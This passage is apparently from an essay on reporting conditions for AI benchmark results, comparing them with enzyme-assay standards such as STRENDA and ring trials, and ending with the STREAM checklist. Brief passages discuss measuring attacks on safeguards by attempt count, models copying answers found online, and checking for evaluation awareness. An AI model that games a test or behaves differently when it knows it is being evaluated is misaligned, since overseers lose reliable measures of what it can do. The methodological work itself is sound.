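Testers can also give a model several attempts at each task. Pass@1 is the score on a single attempt, and pass@2 is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in two attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two results for GPT-5 Pro on the 48 private problems of FrontierMath's hardest tier, one from the ChatGPT web app and one from Epoch AI's own scaffold. The model solved six problems (13%) each time, but not the same six. It solved eight (17%) at least once.

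A report should also explain how the testers picked the answer that counted. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam. When the software told the model whether each answer was right, the extra submissions added 25.2 points to the score. Without this feedback, they added 9.3 points. Even for the lower figure, a question counted as solved if any submission was correct, although a real user would not know which one to believe. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

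### Tools, scaffold and computer

Tools can make a hard test easy. With a Python interpreter, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. OpenAI (2025) warned against comparing this score with those of models that had no tools. A model with web access may also find the answers online. In its own tests, OpenAI blocked some websites, had another model search the transcripts for signs of copying, and marked suspicious attempts wrong. A tester who blocked fewer sites could get a higher score from the same model.

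Scaffolds also differ in how they describe the tools and handle conversations that become too long. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up such a test.

A change to the scaffold can help one model more than another. OpenAI let its models keep up to 256,000 tokens of conversation in context on SWE-bench, which raised o4-mini's solve rate by about 3% and changed o3's by less than 1%.

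How testers access the model can matter as much. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test with simulated customers, between its own interface and the standard one that many companies support. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies and got different scores, partly because some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing.

The computer on which the model works is also a condition of the evaluation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes six runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks but different limits on memory and processor use. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and the score did not change significantly. Beyond that,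 the model could solve tasks in ways that tighter limits had prevented, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase in memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Time limits work similarly, but testers can set them so high that they stop mattering. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for each task, and the leading models rarely or never run out of time.

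### Tasks and graders

Two results reported under the same benchmark name may come from different sets of tasks. OpenAI ran o3 on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 23 would not run on its computers. A model that scores 70% on the 477 has solved 334 of them, so its score on all 500 would be between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on the other 23. Anthropic ran all 500 for Claude 4, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, and has since changed its reasoning settings and the number of runs from one release to the next.

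Benchmarks also change as people find mistakes in them. An update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Terminal-Bench now has a three-part version number. If the first part changes, users must run the test again. If the second changes, they must regrade the old answers, and if only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

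The grader may be a program, a person or another model. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in the program that graded one problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that five leaderboard entries had the problem right after the stored answers were regraded. The tier has 48 problems, so each is worth about 2 percentage points. Model graders make mistakes too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* notes that GPT-4o, the default grader for the MultiChallenge test, often scored answers wrongly, and that a reasoning model such as o3-mini graded much more accurately.

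A published score can also change without a new run. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its Astra model. One score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. Readers need the date of a score and a record of any corrections.

### Safeguards

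Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block them. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, these safeguards lower a model's capability score without making it less capable. Suppose a model could correctly answer 80 of 100 questions about dangerous biology but refuses 50 of those 80. It scores 30%, but anyone who got past the safeguards could get all 80 answers. For this reason, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) want developers to specify which safeguards were active, as part of *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

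Safeguards can also interfere with ordinary tasks. Refusals were among the main remaining errors in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and its maintainers removed two tasks because of them. To measure the size of the effect, testers would still have to run the same model on the same tasks with its safeguards on and off.

### How o3 got two scores on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, when other models managed less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI, which had created the benchmark, tested it and published the results on 18 April (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s o3*). The released model scored about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

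| Condition | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Preview of o3 | Released o3 |
| Tester | The developer | The benchmark's creator |
| Scaffold | Internal, possibly more powerful | Epoch AI's own, with a Python tool |
| Computing budget | Unknown to Epoch AI, possibly larger | Apparently 100,000 tokens per problem |
| Problems | 180, November 2024 version | 290, February 2025 version |

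The 100,000-token figure follows from Epoch AI's change log, which records a tenfold increase to a million tokens in November 2025. Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's runs, so it could only suggest the scaffold, the computing budget and the choice of problems as possible explanations.

The choice of problems probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the later set of 290 kept nearly all of the earlier problems, as seems likely, the model would still score about 15% even if it failed every new problem.

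OpenAI confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation that the released o3 was also a different model from the December preview, tuned for chat and products, and that it had less computing power available at test time. The same organisation tested both models on ARC-AGI-1, where the preview scored 76% on its lower computing setting and the released model scored 53% at medium effort. But the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, so the difference in scores may overstate how much weaker the released model was at mathematics.

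An earlier dispute suggests that such a gap can arise without a new model. OpenAI reported a score of over 32% for o3-mini on FrontierMath when it could use Python, while Epoch AI got 11% with its own scaffold, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. The possible causes were again differences in the scaffold, the budget and the problems.

Readers would also have wanted to know OpenAI's relationship to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. It had access to the questions and answers, except for a planned holdout of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. The funding became public only when OpenAI announced its record, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI's access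 does not show that it trained o3 on the problems, but outsiders would have to rule out such training as another explanation for the score.

Both scores may have been accurate. At least four conditions differed between them, and Epoch AI did not know OpenAI's settings, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each condition contributed to the 15-point gap. The dispute is now historical, since OpenAI has retired o3 from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini 3 Pro later scored 38% on Epoch AI's 290 problems, and Epoch AI has since corrected or removed many of the problems.

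### Where the list should stop

Almost anything about a test can affect its result. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though they did not measure the effect. A reporting checklist that included every such condition would be so long that few people would complete it.

One way to shorten the list of conditions is to report only those that could change the conclusion, so the detail needed depends on the claim. A six-point difference caused by the prompt could reverse the ranking of two models on GPQA-Diamond, but it would not affect the claim that a model does much better than the 25% expected from guessing. For some coding tests, Anthropic suggests treating leads of less than 3 points with scepticism until the testers have documented and matched their configurations.

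One weakness of this rule is that other people reuse scores to draw their own conclusions. A developer may only want to show that a model falls well below a danger threshold, and a rough figure is enough for that. Someone else may plot the same figure on a graph of progress, where the token budget matters a great deal. The rule should therefore cover the comparisons readers are likely to make, as well as the one in the paper.

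Reporting also fails when nobody knows that a setting matters. In Anthropic's study, engineers used the amount of memory that Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends for each task, but their scores did not match the official leaderboard. The software that runs each task has two memory settings, the amount it guarantees and the amount at which it shuts the task down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a brief spike ended the attempt, while the leaderboard's system tolerated temporary spikes. Both teams could have truthfully reported that they used the recommended memory, and a reader would have thought the conditions identical.

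No reporting rule could have made the testers disclose the difference, because they did not know about it. Anthropic found it because its scores did not match the leaderboard's and as many as 6% of its tasks were failing because of infrastructure faults. A good list would therefore include symptoms (how many attempts crashed, ran out of time or returned nothing) as well as settings. Testers would also deposit their configuration files and transcripts, which can preserve details that nobody yet knows are important.

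Depositing such records also helps when a setting does not do what the tester thinks it does. Epoch AI found that one hosting service was not receiving the correct reasoning effort for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high. A tester could have reported "high" in good faith, like the enzymologists who may have measured their pH too early. The number of tokens the model used would probably have revealed the error.

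The list of conditions has to be open to revision. Batzner and colleagues created a shared format for evaluation results, and they included a field only if a program or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary, and others could be expected to supply it. These tests are sensible for keeping a form short, but they would have excluded the memory setting until somebody discovered it. The format does leave room for additional details, and later versions can add fields. It also marks an unknown setting as missing instead of filling in a default, so readers can at least see the gap.

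The compulsory part of a list could then be fairly short. It would contain the settings known to change results by about as much as the differences that people draw conclusions from, and deposited files would hold the rest. When a study found that another setting mattered, the list's maintainers could add it. Terminal-Bench has already used Anthropic's method to set the memory, processor and time limits in version 4.0.

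### Different entries for capability and safety tests

Because a low capability score may reflect only weak elicitation, McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing performance at a range of computing budgets instead of a single score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. For a test of dangerous skills, testers should report results with the safeguards off or explain how they counted refusals. They should also say whether they tuned the scaffold to one model, since tuning may bring out that model's best performance but makes comparisons with other models less fair.

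A safety test of ordinary behaviour should use the product's normal instructions, sampling settings and safeguards. Testers should state where the prompts came from, because the refusal rate on invented requests may differ from the rate on real ones. They should also describe how they checked for evaluation awareness.

A report on a search for a model's worst behaviour has to state how much effort the attacker made. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request once in every 100 attempts. A tester who sends the request once will probably see a refusal. If the attempts are independent, a tester who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.99^100). "The model refused" and "we broke the safeguards" could describe the same model, so the report has to state both the rate per attempt and the number of attempts. Picking the best of several answers similarly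 raises a capability score.

Some details of such a search could help people misuse the model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive material from chemical and biological tests to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body in the model report. A mandatory reporting list could allow the same exception.

The following fields would cover the settings with known effects, with separate entries where the purpose of the test makes a difference.

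| Field | Every test | Capability test | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and access | Exact version, host, interface and test dates | Whether users can get this version | Whether it is the product as deployed |
| Prompt | Full text, including standing instructions and examples | Any tuning of the prompt to the model | Source of the prompts: real users, invented cases or attacks |
| Sampling | Temperature, number of runs and spread of results | Settings chosen to improve the score | Whether settings match the product's defaults |
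| Effort and tokens | Reasoning setting, token cap and tokens used | Scores at several budgets, and whether they are still rising | Budget of a normal user or an attacker |
| Attempts | Number, feedback given and rule for choosing the answer | Single-attempt score beside any best-of-several score | Failure rate per attempt, and chance of at least one failure |
| Tools and scaffold | Name, version, tools, web access and blocked sites | Effort spent on improving the scaffold | Permissions the model had, and any harm it could do with them |
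| Computer | Time limit, processor allowance, guaranteed memory and shutdown limit | Whether a higher limit raises the score | Whether the set-up resembles real use |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, tasks used and tasks left out, with reasons | Developer's access to the questions and answers | Range of situations covered, and checks for evaluation awareness |
| Grader | Program, person or model, with version and accuracy checks | What counts as a correct answer | What counts as harm or refusal |
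| Safeguards | Those active during the test | Result with them off, or treatment of refusals | Result with them on, and methods used to get past them |
| Errors | Crashes, timeouts and missing answers, and how they were scored | Whether errors hid successful work | Whether errors hid harmful behaviour |
| Records | Location of configuration files and transcripts, and dated corrections | Task-by-task results | Sensitive details given to an independent body |

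## Whether fully reported results are comparable results

If a tester fills in every field of the table above fully and truthfully, other people could repeat the test, but they might still be unable to compare its score with one from another test.

The enzyme that ran at 20 reactions per second in one laboratory and 90 in another likewise gave results that were reproducible but not comparable. Results also need to be valid, meaning they measure what their authors claim. Reproducible and comparable results can still be invalid. For example, if two models have memorised the answers to a mathematics benchmark, testers can run both under identical conditions and get the same scores every time, yet learn very little about the models' mathematical ability.

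Enzyme results can be fully reported and still not be comparable. In *From Signals to Measurands*, Schnell (2026) simulated two experiments on the same imaginary enzyme, whose Km was 50 micromolar (µM). The substrate concentration started at 10 µM in one experiment and 200 µM in the other, and the Michaelis–Menten model fitted both sets of data well. Schnell then simulated each experiment 400 times. When the substrate started at 200 µM, 95% of the Km estimates fell between 48.6 and 51.3 µM. When it started at 10 µM, they ran from about 15 µM to 10,000 µM, the highest value the software allowed, and taking four times as many measurements did not help. At concentrations far below Km, the rate is almost proportional to the substrate concentration, so the data determine the ratio of Vmax to Km but neither value separately.

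A STRENDA report of the 10 µM experiment could be complete, because the lists do not require authors to show that their data can determine the constant. An expert might still notice the problem from the range of substrate concentrations, which Level 1A includes.

The argument that a compulsory checklist would make results comparable has four premises:

1. Results depend on the conditions of the test.
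2. The list captures the conditions that matter.
3. Reporters fill it in fully and truthfully.
4. A reader who knows the conditions can match them in a new test or correct for them.

The effects of prompts, token budgets and memory limits already support the first premise for AI, and the third depends largely on enforcement. The other two would matter even if everybody obeyed the rule, because full reporting will not make results comparable if the list misses an important condition or if readers cannot use the conditions it records.

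### Correcting an enzyme result

Enzymologists can sometimes correct exactly for a difference in conditions. A competitive inhibitor blocks an enzyme by occupying the place where the substrate would bind. Its IC50, the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity, therefore rises with the substrate concentration, while its inhibition constant Ki, which measures how tightly it binds, does not.

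The conversion follows from the Michaelis–Menten equation. An inhibitor at concentration [I] multiplies Km by (1 + [I]/Ki) and leaves kcat unchanged. The rate therefore falls to half when Km(1 + [I]/Ki) + [S] is twice as large as Km + [S]. Solving for [I] gives the IC50:

IC50 = Ki(1 + [S]/Km)

An inhibitor with a Ki of 1 µM has an IC50 of 2 µM when the substrate concentration equals Km, and 10 µM when it is nine times Km. Someone who saw only the two IC50 values might think that one laboratory's inhibitor was five times as potent as the other's. A reader who also knows [S] and Km can calculate the Ki of 1 µM from either value. Consistent with the formula, the separately measured Ki values of two inhibitors in *The Importance of the “Time Factor” for the Evaluation of Inhibition Mechanisms* were about half their IC50 values at a substrate concentration equal to Km.

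The correction is impossible without the substrate concentration. Benson, Watterson and colleagues (2017), in *Is systems pharmacology ready to impact upon therapy development?*, tried to build a computer model of part of the pathway that makes cholesterol, which they expected to be among the best studied because statins act on it. Most of the reported IC50 values were unusable because papers regularly omitted the substrate concentration, and most Vmax values were unusable because papers omitted the enzyme concentration. Benson and colleagues found experimental values for only 12 of the 24 parameters they needed. This is the strongest kind of case for a compulsory list, since one extra number in each paper would have made its result usable.

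However, the formula applies only to competitive inhibitors, so the reader has to know how the inhibitor works. It corrects for differences in substrate concentration, but not in temperature, pH or buffer. It also assumes that there is far less enzyme than substrate. *Molecular Characterization of c-Abl/c-Src Kinase Inhibitors Targeted against Murine Tumour Progenitor Cells* describes an assay where this assumption did not hold, so the experimenters had to use a different formula that included the enzyme concentration.

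If substrate concentration were the main reason why laboratories disagree, Ki values from different laboratories should agree much better than IC50 values. Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, tested this with ChEMBL, a public database of measurements from drug research. They compared results from pairs of assays that had tested the same compound on the same target, usually a protein. They then repeated the comparison using only pairs whose other recorded details also matched, such as organism, cell type and assay type.

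| Measurement | What had to match | Pairs differing more than twofold (%) | Pairs differing more than tenfold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC50 | Compound and target | 64 | 27 |
| IC50 | Recorded assay details as well | 48 | 13 |
| Ki | Compound and target | 67 | 30 |
| Ki | Recorded assay details as well | 69 | 32 |
| Ki | Recorded details, with suspect assays removed | 58 | 25 |

Matching the recorded details halved the proportion of tenfold disagreements between IC50 values but excluded almost 99% of the data. Nearly half the remaining pairs still differed by more than a factor of two, which Landrum and Riniker take as roughly the experimental error. The Ki values were no better. Some of their disagreement came from a group of inconsistent assays on the enzyme carbonic anhydrase I that shared an author. Removing these assays and those that overlapped with them reduced the disagreement but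 left very little data.

This test used a poor list of conditions. *Decoding of Inconsistent Biological Data* points out that ChEMBL does not record substrate concentration or buffer composition, both of which are in STRENDA's Level 1A. Two assays could therefore match in every recorded field and still have run under quite different conditions. A fuller list would probably have done better, but nobody can tell from these figures how much better.

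### Whether AI scores can be converted

For most test conditions, AI researchers have nothing like the IC50 formula. The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, illustrates why one would be hard to find. It tests whether models can find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares two ways of running it. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o1 and the newer o3 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them on its recommended version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%.

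Because OpenAI had disclosed that it used the single-answer version, Reed and colleagues could see that the two sets of scores were not comparable, but the disclosure did not let anyone convert one set into the other. No formula could do so from the score alone, because it would have to turn 59% into 35% for o1 and into 44% for o3. Competitive inhibitors are easier to compare. If a laboratory tests two of them on the same enzyme and then changes the substrate concentration, both IC50 values change by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

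Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer version may have been saturated, with both models already at the highest score it could usefully measure. If so, it resembled Schnell's 10 µM experiment, which was run in a range where it could not give the answer. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the answer format may not account for the whole change.

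Comparisons with people have the same problem. Reed and colleagues compare the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with those of human experts, noting that on this benchmark the model took the single-answer version while the experts took the harder one. A model could therefore outscore the experts only because its version was easier.

A correction looks more feasible for the token budget, because AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the budget. Suppose a model scores 40% with 1 million tokens and 50% with 4 million. The budget has doubled twice, so each doubling adds about 5 points, and the model should score about 45% with 2 million. A reader could then compare it with a model someone else tested at 2 million tokens, without running any new tests.

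But that curve applies only to one model on one set of tasks, because the gain from extra tokens varies between models and benchmarks. Testers would therefore have to measure a new curve for each combination of model and benchmark. By contrast, an enzymologist who knows Km for an enzyme and its substrate can use that value for any competitive inhibitor of the enzyme. A curve may also be unreliable beyond the largest budget tested, since no score can exceed 100% and the curve has to flatten somewhere.

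Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, offers a more general conversion. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI has adapted it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a large table of scores and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

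The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The formula therefore gives the same capability to a model that scores 59% on WeirdML and another that scores 72% on ARC-AGI, although the second might look better. As with an enzyme assay, a result is most informative near the middle of the curve, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

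So the index converts results between benchmarks but not between test conditions, because its formula has no term for the prompt, the scaffold or the token budget. If a developer tested its models with ten times as many tokens as everyone else, the higher scores would look like higher capability. The statistical model allows for random scatter in each benchmark's scores, but that does not remove a bias that always favours the same developer. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* partly deals with this by labelling entries in its data with a reasoning setting, such as "GPT-5 mini (medium)". This treats the setting as part of the thing tested, so readers can see the difference but cannot correct for it.

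Researchers could try adding terms for the test conditions. They would need scores for the same models under many different, fully recorded conditions, which a compulsory checklist would help to supply. But one term for each condition would not be enough, because the size of the correction would also depend on the model. The same scaffold change can help one model more than another, as it did with o4-mini and o3 on SWE-bench.

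It is also debatable whether one number can describe a model's capability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that a single scale fits poorly once human test-takers are included, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. It tries a separate scale for each of four skills instead. Unlike a Ki, which describes a physical interaction between two molecules, an ECI summarises a pattern in whatever scores people have collected.

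METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete unit. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, that a model would complete in half of its attempts. GPT-5's is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Although the horizon is measured in hours, it still depends on how METR runs the test. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of tasks, sets limits on tokens and time, and runs each task six times. A different token limit could change the figure a great deal, as it did for AISI's version of the horizon.

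The hours also depend on how METR measures them. It mostly pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. These people do not know the project beforehand, so they probably take longer than someone who does the same work every day. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It has also found that models do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks, so the figure is a less valid measure of what a model could do in a real job.

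METR's estimates for the same models have changed. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current version, with more tasks and new testing software. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a correction to the statistical model in March cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. METR also warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anyone who quotes a horizon should therefore give the version and date.

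METR's results are still easier to compare with one another than most AI scores, because METR itself tests all the models on the same tasks and recalculates old results when it changes its method. The results are comparable because of this common procedure, not because of a formula that readers can apply to other people's results.

### Ring trials of enzyme assays

In a ring trial, many laboratories measure identical samples to see how much their results differ. This can test whether a written procedure contains everything that matters. INFOGEST, an international network of digestion scientists, has run ring trials on α-amylase, an enzyme in saliva and pancreatic juice that breaks down starch.

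Researchers often measure α-amylase with an assay from 1955, which mixes the enzyme with potato starch for three minutes at 20 °C and then measures the sugar released. When eight INFOGEST laboratories used this protocol on two commercial enzyme preparations, their results had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) of up to 87%. The results were not comparable between laboratories, even though the variation within each laboratory was much smaller.

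The network then wrote a tighter protocol, and 13 laboratories in 12 countries tried it. *Interlaboratory validation of an optimized protocol for measuring α-amylase activity* (Freitas, Gwala and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

| | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 20 °C | 37 °C |
| Reaction time | 3 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Measurements | One, at the end | Four, at 3, 6, 9 and 12 minutes |
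| Enzyme solution | Preparation varied | Stir for 20 minutes in an ice bath, use within 30 minutes |
| Starch | A product that often gave cloudy solutions | A different product, wetted with ethanol first |
| Variation within laboratories | 13–18% | 8–13% |
| Variation between laboratories | 66–87% | 15–21% |

Under the old protocol, some laboratories had trouble keeping the mixture at 20 °C because of the room's temperature. The reaction lasted only three minutes, so a solution that started too warm or too cold could distort the whole measurement. The protocol's single reading could not show whether the reaction had stayed linear. Stirring time mattered a great deal for pancreatin, a powdered extract that does not dissolve completely.

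A reporting rule would have missed some of this. All eight laboratories could have honestly reported "potato starch, pH 6.9, three minutes at 20 °C". STRENDA's original lists do not cover mixing. In the 2024 minutes, Kettner records mixing and the dimensions of the reaction vessel among the additions in the new catalogue for biocatalysis.

The laboratories changed several things at once, so Freitas and colleagues do not credit the improvement to any one change. The higher temperature was probably not the main cause, because five of the laboratories also ran the new protocol at 20 °C and the variation between them was only 9–21%. Practice may have helped, since seven of the 13 laboratories had taken part in the earlier study.

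The 15–21% also leaves out one laboratory's results for three of the four samples. For one pancreatic preparation, this laboratory measured 31.5 units per milligram, against an average of 389 for the others. Including that result would raise the variation for the preparation from 15% to about 32%. Freitas and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to problems in the laboratory rather than the protocol. Excluding the results is reasonable if the aim is to judge the protocol, but someone reading a single published result does not know whether it came from a laboratory with similar problems.

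The trial also produced a correction for temperature. In the five laboratories that used both temperatures, α-amylase was on average 3.3 times as active at 37 °C as at 20 °C, so a researcher can divide a result at 37 °C by 3.3 to compare it with an older target set at 20 °C. Freitas and colleagues validated this factor only for their four samples and one kind of starch, and they recommend measuring anything else at both temperatures. Even for the same saliva, the ratio ranged from 2.6 to 4.5 between laboratories. The laboratories could estimate the factor only because they otherwise followed the same procedure.

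A shared protocol can leave out conditions that affect the results. For *INFOGEST inter-laboratory recommendations for assaying gastric and pancreatic lipases activities* (2021), Grundy, Abrahamse and colleagues sent 21 laboratories the same protocol and identical batches of lipases, enzymes that digest fat. Results varied by 4–8% within laboratories but by more than 15% between them. Grundy and colleagues traced part of the difference to the equipment, including the shape of the reaction vessel, the stirring and the volume of the burette that added sodium hydroxide. They regard variation above 15% as high. The improved α-amylase assay would also count as highly variable by that standard, but Freitas and colleagues use a limit of 30% and call the assay a major improvement.

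These trials suggest that laboratories can tell whether a list of conditions is complete only by following the written description and seeing whether they get the same result. When they do not, they can look for the missing condition and add it to the list.

Agreement does not prove that the result is right, however. Schnell points out that a ring trial cannot detect a bias that affects every laboratory alike, such as one caused by a wrong assumption in the shared method. To detect such a bias, researchers need to measure the same quantity by an independent method with different likely errors.

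### Joint tests of AI models

The closest thing to a ring trial in AI is a series of joint tests by government institutes, which formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

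In the pilot exercise in November 2024, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes documented how they tested a model and discussed how differences in method affected the results. They also ran tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. The network's findings for future exercises concern methods and procedure, not the model's scores.

In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. It also compared AI graders with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

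In July 2025, the network published a third exercise, which covered agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The exercise dealt with leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three network members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests.

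AISI says the exercises were meant to develop better shared methods. They therefore resemble INFOGEST's preparatory work more than its trial with 13 laboratories, in which every participant measured the same samples and INFOGEST published how far the results differed.

A full ring trial for AI could have two rounds. In the first, a dozen teams would each receive the same open model (one whose files anyone can download) and a completed checklist from an earlier test, then try to repeat the test from the checklist alone. The spread of their scores would show how much the checklist had left out. In the second round, every team would receive the same ready-to-run software, and the remaining spread would come from things like hardware and chance. The trial would be easier to organise than INFOGEST's in one respect, because the teams could copy the model exactly instead of waiting for samples of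 enzyme and saliva.

### Reporting or standardising

If full reports often show that two scores are not comparable but don't let readers correct for the difference, an obvious alternative is to require everyone to run the same test. The STRENDA Commission's dispute over standard reaction mixtures in November 2024 was about this choice.

Hans Westerhoff proposed standard media similar to the culture media that cell biologists use. Besides the objections about freedom to experiment and unnoticed pitfalls, Peter Halling said that prescribing conditions would not work for people in biocatalysis, who work only towards the highest yield. Johann Rohwer and Jürgen Pleiss thought the burden of reporting was smaller than it looked, since users need not fill in every field and a computer could do most of the work. Kettner records no decision on standard media.

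These arguments all apply to AI. Developers also want the highest result, which is often what the public needs to know from a test of dangerous capabilities. A standard scaffold that suits one model badly could make it look less dangerous than it is. Standard software can also give every tester the same error. For example, testers who all kept MultiChallenge's unreliable default grader could have agreed on the wrong scores. But reporting is probably less work in AI than in enzymology, because the software that runs a test can record most settings automatically.

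Test conditions are also easier to standardise in AI. Two laboratories can follow the same protocol closely and still stir differently, but AI testers can copy a prompt, a scaffold and a memory limit exactly. However, AI tests go out of date much faster than enzyme assays. Researchers still use the α-amylase assay from 1955, while the leading models have already reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

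A tester could combine the two approaches by running the model once under a common procedure, for comparison with other models, and once under whatever conditions bring out its best performance, reporting those conditions in full. Enzymology already does something similar. Clinical laboratories follow fixed reference procedures, while research laboratories choose their own conditions and, ideally, report them. Schnell proposes that the evidence required should depend on the claim. An ordinary paper would state its conditions, keep the raw signal and give an uncertainty, and only constants meant as reference values would also need results from several laboratories and an independent method.

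AI testers could also borrow the idea of a calibration sample. In the α-amylase trial, each laboratory first measured sugar solutions of known strength on its own instrument. The slopes of these calibration curves differed between laboratories by 23–27%. The final results differed less, because the calibration cancelled out part of the difference between instruments. An AI tester could run a widely available reference model alongside the new one and publish both scores. If the reference model did unusually well, readers would know that the test conditions were generous. They could not simply subtract the difference from the new model's score, because the same conditions might have helped one model more than the other.

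## AI reporting checklists and how well published results meet them

The nearest AI counterpart of the STRENDA lists is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025. It is a checklist for how model reports present benchmarks of chemical and biological skills that could help someone make a weapon. Developers use the benchmark results to argue that a model is safe to release, but McCaslin and colleagues say the reports often omit basic details of method. They based STREAM on an earlier checklist by one of them and revised it with comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

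STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would suggest that a dangerous capability is present or absent |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active |
| Model performance | 3 | Number of runs and statistical uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts scored, and who they were |
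| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

For each criterion, a report gets half a point if it includes everything required at the minimum level and a whole point if it also meets the full-credit level. For test size, the minimum is the number of questions the model answered. If the testers used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and an explanation of how they chose the questions. So a developer that ran 477 of a benchmark's 500 problems could not get full credit by stating only the 477.

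Like STRENDA, STREAM sets a standard for how tests are reported, not for the tests themselves. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report could meet STREAM even if the evaluations were "highly flawed", as long as outside reviewers had the information to find the flaws. They therefore warn against using a STREAM score to judge whether a model is safe.

Unlike STRENDA, STREAM also covers the step from a result to a decision. Developers should state whether they set their danger thresholds before running the test, how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. A model report supports a particular decision, whereas other people may use a kcat for purposes its author never thought of.

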